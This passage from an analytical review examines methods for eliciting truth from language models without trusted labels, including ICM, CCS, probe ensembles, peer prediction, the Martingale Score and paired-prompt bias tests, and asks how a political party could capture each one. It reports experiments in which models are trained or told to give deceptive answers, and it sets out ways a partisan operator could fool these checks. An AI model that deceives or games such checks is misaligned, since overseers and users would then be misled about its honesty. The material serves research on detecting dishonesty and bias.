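The other reason is that the correct labels are extremely regular. Every group should get the same label for a given right, so a method can score perfectly while ignoring which group a statement mentions. In the "should" version, it could mark all 8,094 statements "True" and get a perfect score. Equal treatment does require ignoring the group here, so ICM's answers may well be fairer. But regular labels do well on mutual predictability whatever their content, and a doctrine that denied a given right to every group would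 be just as regular.

A longer version of the paper also describes training an assistant. ICM labelled 4,000 examples from a set of about 199,000, and a first reward model, trained on those examples, then labelled the rest. A final reward model trained on the whole set agreed with human moral judgements 71.3 to 75.4 percent of the time. An assistant trained with this final model won 71.7 percent of comparisons against one trained with human labels. The conference version from Alizadeh and colleagues omits this experiment.

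### Whose opinions count as correct

Survey questions about policy have no universally accepted answers, so researchers who apply ICM to them must choose a target. In a George Washington University thesis, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment*, Pei (2026) used OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion polls. Pei reports that ICM's examples and real survey answers scored nearly the same (81.93 and 81.03 percent). On a second dataset, about which of two chatbot responses a certain type of user would prefer, the scores were 77.37 and 77.97 percent. Mahbub and colleagues also found the near-tie on OpinionQA, but the two works evidently describe the same project, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

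The correct answer on OpinionQA was whichever one most members of a party had given. ICM had to determine whether most Republicans would say the government should do more about inequality, which is a factual question that a poll can settle, rather than whether the government should do more. When most Republicans and most Democrats give opposite answers, both answers can be labeled "True" without contradiction.

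ICM's labels were right for 89 percent of claims about Democrats, 90 percent about Republicans and 76 percent about Independents. Mahbub and colleagues also ran the search for 13 countries, where accuracy ranged from 72 percent for Pakistan to 89 percent for Germany. The same coherence objective can therefore recover many groups' views. This is useful to a developer who wants a chatbot to represent different publics fairly, but it doesn't show which public is right.

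Even when the aim is only to describe a group, the most coherent description can be wrong. For the countries where ICM had done worst, the researchers supplied the survey's answer to the question the model was least sure about and reran the search with that answer fixed. With one such answer in each of four splits of the data, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points while coherence fell. Some fall in coherence was expected, because fixing a label can never raise the best possible score.

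A group's majority opinions can also be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three voters consider the three demands about taxes, spending and borrowing.

| | Taxes should fall | Spending should stay the same | Borrowing should not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second voter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third voter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

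Each voter gives up one of the three demands, but two out of three voters support each demand, so a majority supports every demand even though no government can deliver all three together. A rule against accepting all three would force ICM to mislabel at least one of the majority's views. Making a public's opinions coherent can therefore mean changing them, and somebody has to decide which opinion to change.

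Mahbub and colleagues defend coherence by appealing to reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. In this process, a person revises general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Mahbub and colleagues write that a set of values gets its validity from this mutual fit, rather than from each item being correct. In Rawls's account, however, people revise their own values and can refuse a conclusion that seems monstrous. ICM revises labels to fit a model's predictions about a group, without the group taking part. The researchers still checked the results against what people had told pollsters.

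### Confidence where there is nothing to know

A method would be much safer to use on political material if it could recognise value questions and give them low-confidence answers. Canavan and colleagues tested for this ability with Llama 3.1 70B. They combined solutions to school mathematics problems with typically liberal or conservative claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to rework the claims so that none had an objectively correct label.

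Each method gave every claim a truth score. For prompting methods, this was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". Correct solutions should score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims somewhere in between. Let G be the scores on mathematics and P the scores on politics. The test measures

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²],

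where Var is the variance, or how widely the scores spread around their average. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of both kinds of score, so the fraction is the part of the total spread that comes from mathematics. Some invented scores show how it behaves.

| Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +4, half −4 | Half +1, half −1 | 94% |
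| Half +4, half −4 | Half +4, half −4 | 50% |
| Half +4, half −4 | Half +7, half +9 | 33% |

The first row is what a user would want. In the second row, the method assigns as much confidence to its answers about gun rights as to its answers about arithmetic. In the third, it has mainly learned to distinguish political claims from mathematical ones.

Every unsupervised method scored below 60 percent. So did every easy-to-hard method, which is trained with labels on an easy task in the hope that the training will carry over to a harder one. If the two averages are equal, a score of 60 percent means the mathematics scores spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones. Several methods judged the mathematical solutions well, with a better than 80 percent chance of ranking a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods were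 about as confident on political claims as on objective ones.

That conclusion fits some methods better than others. Bootstrapped prompting, which stood in for ICM here as in the LIAR test, was the clearest case of overconfidence. CCS failed in the way the third row describes, separating the claims by the dataset they came from. The researchers admit that mixing two such different kinds of text is unrealistic and made this failure easier. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did well, so the model's activations do contain information that a method could use to avoid confident answers on political claims, though that information might be only the difference between political prose and arithmetic.

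The design of CCS makes overconfidence likely. Its confidence loss penalises a probe for giving both halves of a contrast pair a probability of 0.5, which would be the natural answer when neither is true. The tested version of ICM must also give every claim one of two labels.

Relative confidence doesn't measure which side a method favours. A method that endorsed every liberal claim and rejected every conservative one would score the same as one that did the reverse. One has to know what the base model already favours to guess which side the labels would support when the prompt names no group.

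### The leanings of base models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied three families of open models along with their training text, and asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. To reduce the effect of wording, they used 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each.

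The base models mostly leaned left. They tended to favour a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and to oppose free-market economic policy, but their leanings were weak. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 had no statistically significant position on two of the eight policy issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also leaned slightly toward restricting migration, while the others opposed restricting it. In OLMo 3, the only family with data for every stage, post-training strengthened most of these positions and reversed none. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that earlier studies, mostly about American politics, found stronger left-wing leanings in instruction-tuned models than in their base models.

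The training text leaned the same way. In the pretraining corpora, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. In the two sets of post-training data for OLMo 3, the ratios were 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1, although a smaller share of that data was political. Across the eight issues, the positions in the text correlated with those of the model trained on it at 0.88 on average. Ceron and colleagues stress that this does not prove that the text caused the model's positions. Eight issues is also a small sample, and language models classified the documents as left or right. The researchers compared these classifications with human ones and found that the models had missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

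If these results hold more widely, running ICM on value claims without naming a group would probably return a mild version of the corpus's political leaning. An English-language corpus would produce moderately left-wing answers, and a corpus full of state media would produce different ones. Replacing a company's raters with ICM would therefore give a conservative who distrusts them only part of what they wanted. Left-wing answers from ICM would also not be evidence that progressive values are true.

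### Disputes over the measurements

A weak leaning is hard to interpret because base models often fail to follow a questionnaire's instructions, and their answers may depend more on the format than the content. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher shuffles the options, its answers average out to the exact centre of the scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) therefore warns that a score near the centre mainly indicates a weak signal. So the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested may have stronger associations than their answers showed.

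For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked nine models to react to each in seven ways. To filter out noise, they counted a model as supporting or opposing a post only if its answers agreed well enough across the different prompts. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian politicians and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. The filter is a consistency test, and it relied on another language model to classify the stance of each free-form reply. Human checkers agreed with that model on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments.

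Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a model has a fixed political position to measure. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models on 20 role-play scenarios in four stages, and no model's average moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models shift toward the politics in the prompt, most strongly when it states someone's ideology outright, and concluded that fixed benchmarks cannot measure a model's stance. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that a model's measured ideology may depend on how researchers elicit it. These findings are compatible if a model has a default position that holds until something in the conversation suggests another.

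The labels already in ICM's prompt can lead the model to label new claims from the same political side. Researchers could test for this by running ICM's search on the same set of value claims from many random starting points. If some runs produced liberal labels and others conservative ones, the base model would have no single leaning for ICM to find.

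## Repairs and other checks that need little or no trusted judgement

CCS and ICM often label claims by whichever feature is most prominent in the model, and on political material that feature may be party affiliation. A judge could correct the labels, but then a party could capture the judge. Some researchers have tried to repair the methods using much less trusted judgement, and others have designed separate checks that don't require known correct answers. Only the last of these checks, the paired-prompt test, was made for politics, so the relevance of the others to ideological capture is an inference.

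### Labels on questions that nobody disputes

Everyone agrees that 53 is larger than 41, so a party gains nothing by capturing whoever labels such comparisons. Canavan and colleagues added labels of this kind to CCS. They trained one probe to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions + w × loss on the labelled easy questions.

The easy labels determine which side of the probe counts as true and penalise some of the false features that CCS might otherwise find.

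| What the probe tracks | CCS loss on political claims | Result on number comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | Right |
| Left-wing or right-wing stance | Low | No better than guessing |
| What the government would affirm | Low | Right |

The labels can rule out the second probe but not the third, because the true answer and the government's answer are the same on questions like whether 53 is larger than 41. To separate truth from official endorsement, the labelled questions would have to include some that the government answers wrongly, and someone would have to decide which those are.

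The repair did not work reliably even against political stance. In the LIAR experiment, the combined probe's labels still agreed more with stance than with accuracy. On the computer commands, when nearly all the unlabelled examples were safe, using the easy labels alone worked better than combining them with CCS, at least in the larger model. Using a wider range of labelled easy questions made little difference in a preliminary test on mathematics.

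A party could hardly falsify the easy labels without someone noticing. Controlling the training corpus would be more effective, because the model would then learn little difference between accurate and official claims.

### Combining many probes

Even if political stance is the most prominent feature in a model, truth may be a less prominent one. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which pointed either in random directions or along the directions of greatest spread that PCA finds. They tried two ways of weighting the scores.

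Consensus weighting uses no labels. The researchers added the probes one at a time and gave each a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing group on more than half the examples, or −1 if it did not. This works like a vote, which is more accurate than its individual probes only if their errors are largely independent. If most of the probes partly track stance, the consensus will too.

The other way weights each probe by how well it does on the easy questions. Let q be the chance that a probe ranks a true comparison above a false one. Its weight is then proportional to

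e^((q − 0.5) / 0.1).

A probe with q = 0.95 gets about 90 times the weight of one that guesses, but 127 guessing probes would together still outweigh it, with 59 percent of the total. Their scores would mostly cancel out if the probes had nothing in common, but not if many of them leaned toward the same party.

The most encouraging repair was ensembles of PCA probes, which did not favour stance over accuracy on LIAR, though labels unrelated to either would also pass that test. They did not do consistently well elsewhere. On the mixture of mathematics and political opinions, for example, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy questions was poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Rescaling the probes so that none dominated reduced accuracy when the prompt quoted a professor. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles help against some distracting features but don't solve the problem.

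To defeat a consensus, a party would have to make its line show up in many directions at once, which again would require controlling the corpus. An operator could also try several kinds of ensemble and publish the one that suited the party.

### Normalizing within clusters

Another repair removes the distracting feature before training the probe. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and it is meant for cases like the film reviews that ended in "Banana" or "Shed", which CCS sorted by the added word.

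Ordinary normalization fails here because it uses the same averages for the whole dataset. In an invented example, the two halves of a contrast pair differ along some direction by 6 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 2 when it ends in "Shed", plus or minus 1 depending on which half is true. The average difference over the whole dataset is 4.

| Last word | Difference between the halves | After subtracting the overall average | After subtracting the average for that word |
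|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 7 or 5 | 3 or 1 | 1 or −1 |
| Shed | 3 or 1 | −1 or −3 | 1 or −1 |

In the third column, every "Banana" review has a positive value and every "Shed" review has a negative one, so a probe that splits them at zero learns to distinguish the two words. In the last column, the sign depends only on truth.

The method does not require anyone to identify the two words. It averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which largely cancels whatever reverses between the halves, including truth. A standard algorithm then groups similar averages into clusters, and the method normalizes each cluster separately. On Mistral-7B, an open model, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 percent and that of PCA from 51 to 81 percent. A probe trained with correct labels reached 94 percent. Laurito and colleagues found similar improvements in five other models. They also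 tried to reproduce the original failure with the anti-capitalist Alice on three models, but CCS did well there even with ordinary normalization, which makes the failure look less general.

Canavan and colleagues tried the repair on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt, but it gave no appreciable improvement, presumably because the clusters did not separate the prompts by which solution the professor favoured. They did not test the repair on LIAR.

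The method might do better there if its clusters matched the parties, because it would then remove any tendency to call one party's claims true. But it would also remove part of the truth signal when most of a party's claims are false. Suppose each true claim scores 1, each false claim scores −1, and 90 of a ministry's 100 claims are false. The average score is −0.8, so subtracting it moves the false claims to −0.2, where a little noise could make many of them look true. If all 100 claims were false, they would all move to zero, and the probe would have no signal left for detecting the ministry's false claims.

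Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's knowledge. A model's representation of the official account of a famine is simulated knowledge.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction compares answers from several models, whereas the repairs so far are ways to find better labels inside one model. Economists developed it to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check, such as restaurant reviews. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it for language models that may be too capable for anyone to grade.

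Several models, the participants, answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. Another model, the expert, then estimates how probable one participant's answer is, both with and without seeing another participant's answer. If A_s is the answer being scored and A_t is the answer to be predicted, the score is

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

added up over all the other participants and all the experts. To help it make these predictions, the expert first sees how both participants answered a few earlier questions.

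Suppose the expert gives another participant's answer a probability of 0.20 before it sees anything else.

| Answer being scored | Expert's new probability | Score (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with useful working | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| Too vague to help | 0.20 | 0 |
| Misleading | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The expert only has to identify which answers help it predict the others, not which answer is right. The subtraction also removes the credit that ICM's mutual predictability gives to labels that are easy to predict anyway.

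In the main training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction to rank answers to questions on mathematics, science, law, philosophy and other subjects, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. Four copies of Llama wrote the answers, one of which was told to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth of Llama's size. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly.

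A small expert was often an advantage. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on witnesses than one who can, so a lie does more damage to the juror's predictions and the liar is penalized more.

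The pattern is uneven. When honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model competed, the honest one scored higher on 80 percent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and 77 percent with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but only 44 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one. In another test, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated negatively with correctness. The researchers advise choosing the expert by trying several models on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of whoever supplies those answers.

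The correlation between the average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.66 across subjects in science and mathematics and 0.33 across other subjects. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56. Questions about a government's record are probably more like questions in the humanities and general knowledge than questions in mathematics.

### What peer prediction assumes about beliefs

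The theoretical guarantee concerns honesty, meaning that participants report their own answers unchanged. It assumes that all the participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same expectations about how everyone's answers are related. Under that assumption, no participant can raise their average reward by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives anyone a higher average reward.

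However, some other strategies earn the same reward. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, the answers would be just as useful for predicting one another. A CCS probe has the same ambiguity between its two directions.

Models trained on different texts will not share a prior, so the researchers proved a second theorem that allows priors to differ. It requires the priors to be independent draws from one population, and it needs many participants and experts. The sufficient number of each is

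[16(I + L) / ε] × ln[(I + L) / ε + k / δ].

In the formula, I limits how much one answer can change the expected probability of another, and L limits how far two priors can disagree. Both are in natural-log units. ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, k is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, ε = 0.1, k = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts. The experiments mostly used four participants and one expert, so their success tells us more about the models tested than about the theorem.

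For political capture, the most serious limitation is that an honest answer can be false. If every participant learned the ministry's false account of a famine from the same newspapers, each would be honest in repeating it. The theorem would still apply, and the participants would still be rewarded for repeating the account.

A simple calculation shows how large the reward could be. Suppose half the yes-or-no claims in a set are true, and the party line on them is unrelated to the truth. The expert knows how each pair of participants tends to answer, but not what the party says about each claim.

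| Two participants | How often they agree | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each finds the truth 80% of the time, independently | 68% | 0.10 |
| Each repeats the party line 95% of the time | 90.5% | 0.55 |

The pair repeating the party line scores more than five times as high. A lone truth-teller among participants like these would score zero, because the truth would not help predict anyone else's answer.

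The result changes if the expert already knows the party line. It then assigns each party-line answer a 95 percent probability before seeing another one, so repeating the line scores nothing, while the two truth-tellers still score 0.10. An expert that had read the party's newspapers would give better protection against a shared source, even though weaker experts often did better against ordinary deception. Nobody seems to have tested this.

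The nearest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive participants were told only to give false and convincing answers and had no common story, so a coordinated party line could be harder to resist. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion.

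The method still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, so it doesn't depend entirely on similar models agreeing with one another. A party would therefore have to influence around half the participants, or the text most of them learned from. An operator could make that harder by including models from countries whose governments disagree, but a partisan operator could just as easily leave them out.

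### The Martingale Score

Unlike peer prediction, which compares models to find signs of dishonesty, the Martingale Score is a test for signs of bias in how one model changes its mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule of probability that a rational person should not be able to predict the direction of their next change of belief, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today.

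Let b be the probability that a model gives to a claim before reasoning about it, and Δb the change in that probability afterwards. Over many claims, the researchers fit the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The slope β₁ is the score. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model moves further in the direction it already leaned. In this invented example, three models start with the same beliefs about four official claims.

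| Belief before reasoning | Model A afterwards | Model B afterwards | Model C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Martingale Score | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

For model A, the changes are −0.10, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.10. Multiplying each change by its prior belief's distance from the average of 0.5 and adding the results gives 0.07. The squared distances add up to 0.20, and 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35. Model A has become more entrenched. Model B's beliefs change more than model A's, but its high beliefs are no more likely to rise than its low ones.

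Model C raises every belief in the government's claims by 0.1 and scores zero. Its changes are perfectly predictable, but β₀ absorbs them and the score measures only the slope. A model whose beliefs never change also scores zero, even if it assigns 100% probability to the claim that nobody starved in a famine that killed thousands. A partisan could therefore pass the test by training a model to hold the party line firmly from the start.

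He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper, and opinions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their beliefs. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on research papers and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. With a slope of 0.103, two beliefs that start at 0.1 and 0.9 move about 0.08 further apart with each step of reasoning.

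Asking the models to think critically reduced the average slope only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment more.

On forecasting questions, set-ups with steeper slopes were less accurate. Predictions were slightly better than a coin toss when the slope was near zero and slightly worse when it was 0.04. This makes the score somewhat useful as a warning sign, but the researchers could not show the same link for decisions about research papers, and they could not test it on ChangeMyView, where opinions have no correct answers to check against.

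The score needs no answer key, but it needs a judge to measure belief. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated the probability of the claim after every step. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how GPT-4o responds to an argument. Two people repeated the task on about 20 problems each, and their estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. Adding the same amount to every belief would not affect the slope, because the addition would cancel out of each change, but a judge that found its own side's arguments more convincing with every step could affect it.

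### Mirrored requests from opposing sides

Paired-prompt tests check for political bias directly. The tester sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to defend the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one to defend the Republicans'. A fair model should put equal effort into both, so the tester does not have to decide which party is right.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. The main measure, even-handedness, compares the depth, helpfulness and quality of evidence in the two replies.

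| Model | Even-handedness (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally even-handed, but Opus acknowledged opposing arguments in 46 percent of replies and Sonnet in 35 percent. Models with similar even-handedness can therefore differ in how one-sided their individual replies are. Llama 4 refused 9 percent of requests, the highest rate of the six models.

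Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this test, grading its own replies as well as other models'. It gave two competitors slightly higher scores than itself, which counts against simple favouritism. When Anthropic tried other graders, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85 percent. But agreement between models is weak evidence of fairness if they learned the same political assumptions from similar text.

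Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the choice of grader can matter a lot for a particular model. On a sample of 250 prompts, Sonnet and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only noted that the issue was complex, or one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Sonnet marked the same pairs as uneven. The two graders had the same instructions but apparently weighted them differently.

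The company had commercial and political reasons to publish a good result. Fortune (2025) reported that it published the result while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A month earlier, OpenAI had said that its own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its previous models (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that measures several dimensions of bias in ChatGPT's written replies but excludes answers that rely on web search, so it would miss any slant that comes from retrieving state media.

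Anyone who wanted to defeat a paired-prompt test could try to control the grader or its instructions, but choosing the pairs would be easier. A ministry could ask for one essay praising its grain reserves and another praising its railways, and a model that wrote both equally well would pass. An outsider could catch this by reading the pairs. They could also test the grader without an answer key, by writing some pairs in which the left-wing reply is clearly better and others in which the right-wing reply is better by the same margin. A fair grader should mark both sets down equally.

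Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for disputes about values, but not for disputes about what happened. A model that defended "people starved" and "nobody starved" with equal skill would get a perfect score for even-handedness. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate goal for Claude, and the paired prompts don't measure it. Someone must therefore decide before the test which disputes are factual, and a government that wanted to hide a famine would want to make that decision itself.
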